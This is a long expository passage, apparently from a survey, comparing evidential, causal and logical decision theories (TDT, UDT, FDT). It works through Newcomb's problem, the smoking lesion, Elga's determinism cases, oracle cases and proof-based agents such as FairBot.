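Learning that she two-boxes discards the one-box worlds and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging moves the probability of each one-box world to the two-box world with the same contents, so her confidence in the million stays at 50%. Fusco (2023) gives an everyday example in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Learning that she owns a Rolex and not a Timex should make a person more confident that she is rich. But buying a Rolex would make her poorer, so causally supposing that she owns one makes her less confident that she is rich.

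The fourth version comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose methods are now standard in statistics. It writes the conditional as an intervention:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows how this works in the smoking lesion case. The model has an equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a random term for whatever the model leaves out. To find out what would happen if the agent smoked, one deletes the equation for smoking, sets that variable to "smokes" in the other equations, and recomputes. The equation for the lesion stays the same because smoking does not cause the lesion.

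In Jeffrey's smoking gene example, the smoker conditions on her choice and puts her risk of cancer at 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits. Under an intervention, her chance of having the bad gene stays at 30% either way, so her risk is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7% in both cases. Continuing is then about 4.7 units better than quitting on Jeffrey's scale, instead of 1.8 units worse.

Deleting the equation treats the choice as if it came from outside the model. Real choices have causes, and a predictor studies those causes. Logical decision theorists such as Yudkowsky and Soares still use an intervention, but on a different variable.

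Lewis thought that causal decision theorists disagreed mainly in emphasis and formulation. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls finding this view too ecumenical when he was a young follower of the theory. Gallow proves that the formulas of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce give the same scores under certain assumptions. The important ones are that there is always a fact about what each act would lead to, and that the agent has no evidence from the future. The second assumption becomes important in cases that involve an oracle.

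Brian Hedden suggests that "counterfactual decision theory" would be a better name for CDT, and Gallow replies that the founders' theories were counterfactual all along. An example in Ahmed's draft shows why the word "causal" can mislead. An assassin knows that an equally good backup will shoot if and only if he doesn't. His shot would cause the victim's death, but the victim dies either way. The death therefore shouldn't count against shooting when he compares it with not shooting, and in the counterfactual formula it doesn't. In CDT, what an act "brings about" means the difference the act makes.

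### Two boxes, whatever the probability

Let p be the player's confidence that the million is in the opaque box. Because her act doesn't affect the contents, all four versions use the same p for both options. As in the first section, one-boxing scores 1,000,000p and two-boxing scores 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing is $1,000 ahead whatever p is. Fusco points out that p can still change while the player deliberates. It falls to 1% if she becomes sure that she will take both boxes, and rises to 99% if she becomes sure that she will take one. The scores in these two cases match the two rows of Jeffrey's ratifiability table, and two-boxing is $1,000 ahead in both.

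The calculation is a dominance argument. One option dominates another if it does better in every state. If the states have the same probabilities under both options, the dominant option has the higher expected utility, because each term in its sum is at least as large as the matching term in the other option's sum.

The student who decided not to study also argued from dominance, and she was wrong because the argument works only if the states are independent of the acts. Evidential theorists require probabilistic independence, in which learning of the act leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged, while causal theorists require causal independence. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes both from logical independence, which requires only that every combination of act and state is possible. Passing the exam is logically independent of studying, since students can study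 and fail, or pass without studying. But it is neither probabilistically nor causally independent of studying, and the lack of either kind of independence is enough to explain the student's mistake.

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice, so whether the dominance argument is valid depends on which kind of independence it requires. Each side thinks the other has made the student's mistake. A two-boxer can't settle the matter by pointing out that two-boxing wins in both columns of the table, because evidential theorists know that and deny that it is enough.

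The argument for requiring causal independence rests on the purpose of deliberation. Joyce, whom Gallow quotes, holds that to evaluate an act is "to ask what would happen were it to be done". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good".

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a friend who helped prepare the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the player. If the opaque box is empty, the friend signals "both", since $1,000 is better than nothing. If it holds the million, the friend also signals "both", since $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. The player therefore knows the signal in advance and can follow the advice without seeing it, even if the friend doesn't exist.

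An evidentialist can reply that the friend's advice suits a player who knows what is in the boxes. Such a player would take both under EDT too, but this player doesn't know the contents, and people should act on the evidence they have. This reply is right in some cases. Rescuers who don't know which of two shafts some trapped miners are in may do best to block neither against a flood, although someone who knew would tell them to block the one with the miners in it. But the rescuers don't know which shaft they would be told to block, whereas the Newcomb player knows the friend would tell her to take both boxes and takes only one anyway, so the friend is a harder case for the evidentialist than the miners.

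In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow removes the $1,000 to isolate the disagreement. There are two boxes, left and right, with identical contents. Each holds $100 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the player would take the left one, and $10 if it foresaw the right one. EDT values the left box at $90 more than the right, so an evidential agent would pay up to $90 to take it, while CDT is indifferent between them. A friend who can see into the boxes would see the evidential agent paying for one of two boxes with the same money inside.

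Gallow admits that taking the left box is intuitive, but attributes this to an illusion of control. The player controls what she has reason to believe about the boxes, and mistakes this for control over what is in them. Evidentialists will not be persuaded, because a player who pays $80 for the left box ends up with $20, while one who takes the right box for free ends up with $10. The two sides disagree about whether that comparison is relevant, so the example clarifies the causal view without forcing anyone to accept it.

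### When the past and the laws already fix the act

CDT tells an agent to hold fixed what she can't affect, which seems to include both the distant past and the laws of nature. Schwarz describes in *Decision-making under determinism* why this is difficult. If the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together settle what she will do, so she can't suppose that she does something else while keeping both. She can either keep the past and suppose that a small miracle breaks a law, as Lewis proposes, or keep the laws and suppose that the past was different all the way back.

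Ahmed uses two betting cases, one about the past and one about the laws, against theorists who follow Lewis and keep the past fixed. The previous section described Alice, who believes in determinism and can bet on whether the past determined that she would take the second bet. Ahmed's draft *Causal Decision Theory is false* states the case more exactly. Its agent, Suzie, raises her hand to take the first bet and lowers it to take the second. Both bets concern P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she lowers her hand.

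Under Lewis's rule, the nearest worlds where she raises her hand and the nearest where she lowers it all match the actual world on that day, so P is either true in all of them or false in all of them. CDT therefore recommends the first bet, as it did to Alice, although Suzie knows that it will lose her $1 and that the second would win her $1. Ahmed adds that in the worlds CDT considers, the first bet pays $10 only where a miracle has broken the laws of nature. Suzie is certain that those laws hold.

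Causal theorists compare the case to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but Ahmed thinks his case is stronger. He reports that everyone he tried it on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred the second bet. He also points out that many sensible people believe both that they are free and that their acts have determining causes, while hardly anybody believes in an infallible predictor.

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz says he doesn't share Ahmed's intuition about the past and that the informal wording makes it seem more plausible than it is. "The past is such that it causes you to lower your hand" implies that you will lower your hand, so its truth may be partly up to you. A proposition purely about an ancient state of the world avoids this objection, but it is harder to have a firm intuition about.

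Giving up determinism does not easily solve the causal theorist's problem. Ahmed's draft replaces P with a proposition Q about the distant past that has a 20% probability if the agent takes the first bet and 80% if she takes the second. The first bet pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT recommends the first bet because it is $2 better whether or not Q is true. But the agent should expect to lose 20 cents if she takes the first bet and win 20 cents if she takes the second.

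Ahmed's other case is about the laws themselves, and Schwarz does share his intuition about it. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, gives a simple version. An agent thinks that D, a deterministic theory such as a deterministic form of Newtonian mechanics, is more likely true than false. She can endorse D by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down. She cares only about being right, so it seems obvious that she should endorse it.

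CDT gives a different answer on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which allows miracles. Suppose she is 90% confident in D and thinks she is equally likely to raise her hand or not, whether D is true or false. Assume also that if D is false, it would have been false whatever she did.

- There is a 45% chance that D is true and she will raise her hand. In that case, endorsing D would be right. But keeping her hand down would have required a miracle, which would have made D false, so denying it would also have been right.
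- There is a 45% chance that D is true and she will keep her hand down. Raising it would then have required a miracle and made D false. So endorsing would have been wrong, and denying is wrong too.
- There is a 10% chance that D is false, and then only denying is right.

Endorsing D therefore scores 0.45 and denying it scores 0.55. She is told to deny a theory that she is 90% sure of.

A causal theorist could respond by keeping the laws and letting the past vary. Elga's second case is a problem for this response. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900 guarantees, if D is true, that the agent now raises her hand. The truth of H is worth a large amount, M, to her, and keeping her hand down is worth a small amount, T. Keeping her hand down gains her T whether or not H is true, and she can't affect the state of the world in 1900. This is Newcomb's problem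 with H in place of the million, so a causal theorist should want her to keep her hand down.

Elga proves that no theory of a very broad kind can give both answers, to endorse D in the first case and to keep her hand down in the second. The proof covers every theory that values an option by averaging over outcomes with probabilities that suppose the option, however it does the supposing. That includes EDT and all four versions of CDT above. Write P_up for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P_down for those on the supposition that she doesn't. The proof can be put in four steps:

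1. Endorsing D must score higher in the first case, so P_up(D) > P_down(not D).
2. Keeping her hand down must score higher in the second case, so M × P_up(H) < M × P_down(H) + T. This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H).
3. If D is true and she raises her hand, H is true. If H is true and she doesn't raise it, D is false. So P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H), and P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D).
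4. Joining these gives P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D) < P_up(D). A number can't be smaller than itself, so the two verdicts are inconsistent.

Evidential theorists can easily avoid the problem, because they don't accept the two-boxing verdict in the second case. Causal theorists have to give something up. Elga, a causal theorist himself, surveys the options without choosing one.

One option is to let the past vary and accept one-boxing in this strange case, where the agent cares about the exact state of the world in 1900. Ordinary Newcomb problems might be unaffected, since a slightly different microscopic past needn't change what is in a box. Another option is to leave impossible combinations out of the calculation. Elga credits a proposal of this sort to Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020). Boris Kment similarly argues in *Decision,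 causality, and predetermination* that an agent should evaluate each option assuming it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect.

In Suzie's case this removes the $10 win and the $10 loss, leaving a sure loss of $1 on the first bet and a sure gain of $1 on the second, so she takes the second. Ahmed objects in his draft that CDT must count all four outcomes, so dropping two of them means abandoning the theory. The repair may also favour one-boxing in ordinary Newcomb problems. A perfect predictor who worked from the laws and the past would seem to rule out two of the four outcomes there as well, and the remaining two favour taking one box.

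Williamson and Sandgren are more radical in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. One of their two suggestions is to add impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals, so that there could be a world where the past and the laws are as they actually are and the agent still does something else. This would block step 3 of the proof. It would also make it hard for a causal theorist to complain that logical decision theories rely on impossible suppositions.

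Fusco replies to Elga differently. Elga's proof applies one set of probabilities to both problems, but Fusco argues that an agent's probabilities change once the agent learns what the prizes are. The agent starts to lean towards an act, becomes more confident of doing it, and so becomes more confident that it was predicted. Fusco treats the laws of nature as one more predictor.

Her example is a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very accurate predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted she would go. She starts out 75% confident that it predicted she would stay. Staying has an expected value of 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and going has an expected value of 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. As she leans towards staying, she grows more confident that the money is in Hoboken, so she stays.

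Now suppose she instead faces a Newcomb problem with the same starting probabilities. A predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it predicted that she would stay, and $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus either way. Going is $5 better whatever was predicted, so she goes, becoming less confident of the $20 as she settles on going. She started both problems with the same probabilities but chose differently, and her final probabilities in the two problems differ. Fusco concludes that Elga has shown only that no single set of final probabilities supports both choices, which is less than his argument needs.

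The reply exposes a gap, but changing probabilities alone do not close it in Elga's pair of cases. Suppose the agent always treats the state of the world in 1900 as unaffected by her choice, so that P_up(H) = P_down(H). Then the chain in step 4 gives P_up(D) ≤ P_down(not D) for any probabilities, including her final ones, so endorsing D never scores higher than denying it. To get the right answer about the laws, the causal theorist must also let the past vary or drop step 3. Fusco identifies step 3 as an assumption, since it requires impossible combinations to keep probability zero even under causal supposition.

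### News from the future

The other trouble comes from agents who know about a future event because that event caused their knowledge, for example through a time traveller or a reliable oracle. Lewis set such cases aside in 1981 as "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Gallow argues that they create no new problem for CDT. In his view, some of the cases show that philosophers have misunderstood how to suppose an act, and the rest raise problems that CDT already faced.

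Gallow's first example of a misunderstanding is a bet on a fair coin that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. Before the agent decides, an oracle tells her that the coin will land tails. If supposing that she bets means giving heads its objective chance of 50%, the bet has an expected value of $25, so under CDT she should take a bet she knows she will lose. Jack Spencer answers that the oracle's knowledge changes the chance. Gallow thinks the chance is still 50% and the mistake was using it to evaluate the bet.

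He appeals to an observation by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. If someone declines a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, people say she would have won, not that she would have had a 50% chance of winning. Betting doesn't affect how the coin lands, so people keep the result the same when they suppose she had bet. If the agent with the oracle reasons this way, betting is worth −$50 to her, and she declines.

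This defence supports CDT in general but not Lewis's older version of it, because on Gallow's reading Lewis's formula uses exactly the chances that lead to the bad bet. The formulas that agree about Newcomb's problem give different answers once the agent has evidence from the future.

In another case, Santa has left two gifts, one for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent has a purely decorative sticker to put on one of them, and the oracle says that the gift she puts it on contains the toy. Orthodox CDT is indifferent about where she puts the sticker, though putting it on her own gift is tempting, and Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a theory on which she should. Orthodox CDT takes the oracle's evidence into account first and then supposes the act, while Hitchcock reverses the order. Gallow sides with orthodox CDT. The sticker doesn't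 change what Santa put in the gifts, and anyone who had looked inside would think it foolish to pay for the right to place it.

The oracle's news can also concern something that the agent does influence. A pauper is about to go into battle, and his chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without it. Armour would cost him his life's savings, which he values a tenth as much as his life. An oracle tells him that he will survive. He can't conclude from this that armour is a waste of money, because the oracle didn't say that he would survive whatever he did. If he buys the armour and lives, it probably saved his life.

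Let c be his confidence that he will buy it. On Gallow's figures, buying is worth 9 + c and not buying is worth 11 − 9c, so under CDT he should buy if c is above one fifth and not buy if it is below. CDT's advice therefore depends on what he expects to do. Gallow considers this a defect in CDT, but points out that Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus shows the same kind of dependence with an ordinary predictor and no news from the future.

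## Logical decision theories choose the output of a procedure

When causal decision theorists suppose that a player takes one box, they change her act but hold fixed her reasoning and any prediction based on it. Logical decision theorists suppose instead that her reasoning reached a different conclusion, so the prediction changes too.

Yudkowsky states the family's common principle as "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm." The algorithm is the whole calculation that takes the agent from her beliefs and desires to a choice. Its output is logical in the sense that, like the sum of two numbers, it doesn't depend on who does the calculation or when. If a twin runs the same calculation, or a predictor models it, the agent treats what they do as depending on her choice. Soares and Levinstein add that the theory still tells her which act to perform, not which algorithm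 to have.

### From superrationality to functional decision theory

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a form of this idea in 1983 for the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Hofstadter argued that players who know they are equally rational should expect to reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is best if both pick it. He called this "superrationality". Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) presents his theory as a formal version of it.

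In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier extended the point to promises and threats. He argued that an agent should judge an act by the plan it belongs to, so she can have reason to keep a promise even after the other party has done their part. The computer scientist Gary Drescher argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that an act can be a means to an end without causing it. He also devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can see into both boxes.

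In 2009, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* turned these arguments about what to choose into a design for a program, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky sketched timeless decision theory (TDT) the same year in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and published it at length in 2010. He added logical facts to causal graphs.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. He enlarged the causal model to include the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause an agent's act, so that her state of mind can be a cause of both the act and the prediction. Soares and Levinstein call this a very non-standard version of causal decision theory.

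Functional decision theory (FDT) followed in 2017. Soares and Levinstein describe it as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT. It added a name for the relation between an agent and her predictor, and a formula similar enough to that of causal decision theory for the two to be compared directly.

### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation subjunctive dependence and explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly sure that the other shows it too. Neither calculator affects the other, but both displays depend on the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function.

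Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the inference doesn't depend on an ordinary common cause, such as the history that any two calculators on Earth share. It would be just as good if humans had built one calculator and aliens on the other side of the universe, who had discovered arithmetic independently, had built the other.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has a sharper argument against the common cause. A calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both set to multiply 123 by 456, and an observer knows the exact physical state in which each one starts. Under the standard rules for causal graphs, if neither of two events causes the other and she knows all the causes of both, learning about one should give her no further information about the other. But if she hasn't done the multiplication and hears that the Mars display shows 56,088, she will conclude that the Venus display does too.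 Since the product was the only relevant fact she didn't know, Yudkowsky concludes that her graph needs a node for it, with an arrow to each display.

This node behaves much like an ordinary hidden cause. If three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, an observer who did not know the answer would trust 56,088. She would not need the node if she had already done the calculation herself. But an agent who is still deliberating has not finished computing her own decision, so she is likewise ignorant of what her procedure will output.

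Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down what it shows. Her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. (The scribe isn't adding anything up, so they are using the term more widely than their definition allows.)

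Correlation alone does not make one thing depend on another. If the Paris calculator is pink and one in Tokyo happens to be pink too, neither colour depends on the other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green calculator.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the player corresponds to the second calculator. The model may be imperfect, just as a cosmic ray may make a calculator show a wrong digit, and this weakens the dependence without removing it. An arterial lesion doesn't work out what anyone will decide, so on this view its presence does not depend on anyone's decision function. (Whether a predictor who only uses statistics about similar people counts as a second calculator is disputed.)

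### Moving the intervention

The causal formula and the functional formula can now stand side by side:

CDT: EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(Act = a)) × U(o)

FDT: EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph of what depends on what, and x for what she has observed. In the causal formula, she sets the variable for her physical act and recomputes everything downstream of it. In the functional formula, she sets the variable for the output of her decision function, which Soares and Levinstein describe as intervening on the algorithm rather than the action. Her act and any predictions of it are downstream of that output, so they change with it. Her graph must therefore contain logical dependencies as well as causal ones.

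The formulas also differ in how the agent uses her observation x. A causal agent conditions on x, while a functional agent uses x to pick which output she intervenes on. This makes no difference in the cases below, where the agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses.

TDT has an earlier version of the same formula. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the "if" is the counterfactual "if this computation yielded a, then o would result". Yudkowsky describes three steps for working it out:

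1. The agent draws a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations.
2. She conditions on the starting state of her own computation, including her beliefs and desires.
3. She sets the node for her computation's output to each option in turn and recomputes what follows.

The second step resembles Eells's tickle defence, in which self-knowledge removes the agent's link to both the lesion and the predictor. In Yudkowsky's graph, the link to the predictor remains because it runs through the output of the agent's computation, which she doesn't yet know.

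The evidential, causal and functional formulas can give different scores only when the agent's act is correlated with something it does not cause, such as a prediction or a lesion.

Writing down the functional formula poses a puzzle. The agent's model must contain a variable for the output of her function when run on that same model. The variable's name must therefore describe the whole model, including the variable itself, so the model seems to have to contain a complete copy of itself.

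The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that such self-description is possible, and programmers use the same technique, called quining, to write programs that print their own text. An English example is the instruction: Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks: "Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks:" Anyone who obeys it reproduces the whole instruction. The instruction describes itself by containing a quotation and a rule for using it.

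The agent can also name the variable without knowing its value, just as a person can write "6288 + 1048" before adding. She assumes each possible output in turn and works out what would follow, so she doesn't have to run her whole decision process inside itself, which would never end.

All but one of these assumed outputs are logically impossible, because a deterministic function has only one output for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function, but they found that it has the same problem. The predictor has modelled the function she really uses, so she would have to imagine its predicted output changing to match the other function's. She would again be supposing that a fixed function has an output it doesn't have. Nobody has a general method for working out what follows from such suppositions, so the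 FDT formula takes the graph G as given.

### The psychological twin

The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. The twins know that they reason the same way, but neither can affect what the other does.

A causal agent therefore reasons as she does about the boxes. Defecting is worth $1,000 more to her than cooperating, however confident she is that her twin will cooperate. So she defects, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000.

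A functional agent draws one node for the decision function and an arrow from it to each twin's act. If she sets the node to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. Her function therefore outputs "cooperate".

An evidential agent also cooperates, because her cooperation would be evidence that her twin cooperates. A functional agent cooperates because both acts are outputs of the same calculation. Suppose instead that an opponent's choices correlated with the agent's only by chance. The correlation would give an evidential agent a reason to cooperate, but a functional agent would defect because her model would include no dependence between the two choices.

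Yudkowsky defends the shared node by comparing it with arithmetic. The number 91 is not prime, since it is 7 × 13, but a person who hasn't noticed this can imagine that it is. She should then at least imagine it being prime everywhere, rather than prime in some places and composite in others. In the same way, an agent who imagines her procedure giving a different answer should imagine it giving that answer to her twin too. Yudkowsky argues that imagining the same procedure giving two different answers is visibly inconsistent, whereas imagining it giving a different answer everywhere is inconsistent only in a way she hasn't yet discovered.

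He also gives the causal theorist's reply, which is that she is imagining a change in a physical variable, her own act, and not thinking about algorithms. Her supposition would then involve no contradiction in arithmetic, only a physical event that doesn't fit with what came before, like Lewis's small miracle. So the comparison with 91 supports logical decision theory only if the agent should think of her choice as the output of a calculation.

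The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote and each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. Causal agents who expect the others to stay at home also stay at home. Functional agents vote if they know that they all reason alike, because each compares what happens if all ten vote with what happens if nobody does.

### Newcomb's problem with a node for the function

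In Newcomb's problem, the functional agent's graph has an arrow from her decision function to her act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in the opaque box. She calculates as follows:

1. She sets the function's output to "one box". Her body then takes one box, and the predictor expected this with 99% probability. The option scores 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000.
2. She sets the output to "two boxes". Her body takes both, and the million is there only if the predictor made a mistake. The option scores 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.
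3. Since 990,000 is larger, the function outputs "one box".

These are the evidential scores, but the functional agent can calculate them even when she is certain of what she will do. An intervention doesn't require dividing by the probability of the act, so she can score acts that have probability zero.

A common objection is that an agent who follows this reasoning will become almost sure that she takes one box, and therefore 99% sure that the million is there, so she should take the $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she would take both boxes only if her function output "two boxes", in which case the predictor would probably have left the opaque box empty. Without believing that any signal travels back in time, she refuses to suppose that her act is different while the function that produces it, and the prediction of that function, stay the same.

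This answer shows that the theory is stable, since the agent's confidence that she will one-box does not undermine her reason for doing so, but it doesn't show that she is right to refuse the causal supposition. A causal theorist who thinks the agent can consider her act on its own will think the answer only restates the rule.

### The smoking lesion needs two functions

A causal theorist can reuse her Newcomb graph for the smoking lesion by renaming the variables, but a functional theorist has to draw a new graph because the predictor's forecast depends on the decision function and the lesion doesn't. To draw it, she has to specify how the lesion makes people smoke.

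Yudkowsky and Soares say that the lesion affects whether people smoke by changing what they want. Someone with the lesion has a utility function that assigns smoking a value of $1,000, while someone without it has one that assigns −$1. Since FDT takes the agent's values as part of its input, these are two different decision functions, and the lesion determines which one controls the agent's act. The agent has to choose without knowing which utility function is hers.

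Take an agent who does have the lesion, and let p be her probability that she has it. Let q be her probability that the no-lesion function outputs "smoke". Surviving is worth $1,000,000, and people with the lesion have a 1% chance of escaping cancer, so survival contributes $10,000 to the score if she has the lesion and $990,000 if she doesn't. She evaluates everything with the utility function of a person who likes smoking, although she doesn't know that she is doing so. Her two options score:

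Smoke: p × (10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

Refrain: p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

The probability p is the same in both lines because changing the output of her function does not change whether she has the lesion. The no-lesion terms are also identical, because in that case the other function controls her act. Smoking therefore scores 1,000p higher than refraining, so she smokes. For example, if p is 20% and q is zero, smoking scores 794,200 and refraining scores 794,000.

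The correct value of q is zero, since an agent who slightly dislikes smoking has no reason to smoke. So in a population of functional agents, those with the lesion smoke and the rest don't. Smoking would be conclusive evidence of the lesion, but the functional agent would smoke anyway, because refraining wouldn't prevent the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on this result, because they consider the case "badly confused" and say they discuss it only for its historical importance. But the calculation shows that FDT can favour both one-boxing and smoking without contradiction.

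Yudkowsky had drawn a similar graph in 2010 for a less contrived case. In it, a gene called CGTA makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, although chewing protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Yudkowsky supposes that people without the gene use evidential reasoning and so avoid gum, while people with it use another procedure that leads them to chew.

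The gene determines which procedure a person runs, but it can't affect what either procedure outputs. A member of the second group who is considering avoiding gum should therefore imagine everyone who reasons like her avoiding it too. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and more of these people would die.

Soares and Levinstein apply the same restriction to a harder case, James Joyce's Murder Lesion. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more inclined to shoot and also makes them miss. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. FDT's output for given inputs is a mathematical fact, so, as Soares and Levinstein point out, a lesion can't change it. This rules out the arrow one would naturally draw from the lesion to the decision, so the case must say how else the lesion affects behaviour.

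In the version Soares and Levinstein work out, some people shoot or hold fire automatically, whatever FDT outputs, and the lesion makes automatic shooting more likely. The rest follow FDT, and one in five of them has the lesion. For those who follow FDT, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT tells them to shoot. They concede that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, which they attribute to factors that FDT doesn't control. They add that the correct answer can change if the story is filled in differently. A functional theorist therefore needs more information than a causal theorist to give a verdict on such a case.

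### A test with precommitments

In his 1969 article, Nozick thought one-boxers owed an explanation of what difference between Newcomb's problem and the medical cases justifies ignoring dominance in the first but following it in the others. But he added that if they had none, two-boxers shouldn't be quick to conclude that they are right, because someone would still have to explain why the medical cases seem so much clearer.

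Yudkowsky answered in 2010 with a test that uses a causal agent's own preferences. Suppose she can irrevocably bind herself to take one box before the predictor examines her. She will gladly do so, because the binding causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. At 99% accuracy, it raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. She has no reason to bind herself not to chew gum, or not to smoke in the lesion case, because the binding would not remove the gene or the lesion and she would lose the benefit of chewing or smoking.

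So the two kinds of case differ even by causal standards. Yudkowsky calls this a preliminary argument. It is limited because the causal agent wants to bind herself only before the prediction is made. By the time she faces the problem, the predictor has left, and a binding to take one box is as useless to her as a binding not to smoke. The test shows that the two problems differ in at least one structural respect, but it supports one-boxing only if one also accepts that an agent should act as she would earlier have bound herself to act.

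### Dominance depends on what one holds fixed

The main argument for two-boxing is that it dominates one-boxing, leaving the player $1,000 richer whatever is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this assumes the causal way of supposing an act, because it requires varying the act while keeping the prediction fixed. They compare this to imagining that a calculator adding 6288 and 1048 shows 3159, although the sum is still 7336 and the calculator still works.

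Other ways of supposing an act lead to other versions of dominance. In the functional version, the player holds fixed the dependence between her function and the prediction, and asks whether switching the function's output ever makes her worse off. Switching from one box to two then nearly always costs her money. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an evidential version, in which one act dominates another if its expected value, conditional on her doing it, is higher. By that definition, not smoking dominates smoking. They conclude that dominance isn't a neutral test between theories, because each theory passes its own version.

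Their evidential version is a poor example because it compares only averages, whereas dominance normally means that an act does at least as well in every state. But their point also holds for the evidential version described earlier, which requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts.

This removes one argument for two-boxing but doesn't provide one for one-boxing. Causal theorists also have independent reasons for holding the contents of the box fixed. For example, a friend who could see into the box would tell the player to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that their own version of dominance settles the question. They prefer to compare theories by how much utility each theory's followers obtain, but causal theorists reject that standard too.

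### How the members of the family differ

UDT starts from a program rather than a causal graph. *Towards a New Decision Theory* models the agent as a program S that takes an input X, made up of all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S, or a logically equivalent program, with that input receives Y. Dai treats the physical universe as a large program that contains S. The agent has preferences about how such world-programs run, and it chooses the output with the highest expected utility across them. It works out what each output would lead to using what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", whose workings he leaves unspecified.

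Other theorists derive the consequences by formal proof. The agent adds "my algorithm outputs a" to a proof system as a premise and looks for what follows. Yudkowsky uses a program called FairBot to illustrate how proofs can link decisions. FairBot plays the prisoner's dilemma against other programs whose code it can read. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

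Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Suppose there were a proof that both cooperate. Each copy would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can itself prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself. So a proof that both cooperate exists, and both copies find it.

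In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein examine one approach based on graphs and one based on proof search. The table compares the main versions.

| Theory | What the agent supposes | Act or policy | How she derives the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | This computation yields a | Act | Intervention on a causal graph with added logical nodes |
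| UDT | Program S returns Y on input X | Output for the input received; a whole policy in a 2010 revision | An unspecified "mathematical intuition" about programs that contain or mirror S |
| FDT | The function FDT(P, G, x) outputs a | Act in the 2017 formula; policy in its authors' preferred version | Intervention on a graph of logical and causal dependence, taken as given |
| Proof-based theories | The agent's algorithm outputs a | Act, in programs such as FairBot | Deduction in a formal proof system |

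A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Yudkowsky and Soares think choosing policies instead of acts matters only in some problems with several agents, and they leave it out to keep their formula simple. Yudkowsky regards both graphs and proofs as incomplete ways of deriving consequences. Nobody has a general procedure for building the graphs, and the proof-based method sometimes gives strange results.

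### Separating the rule from the logic

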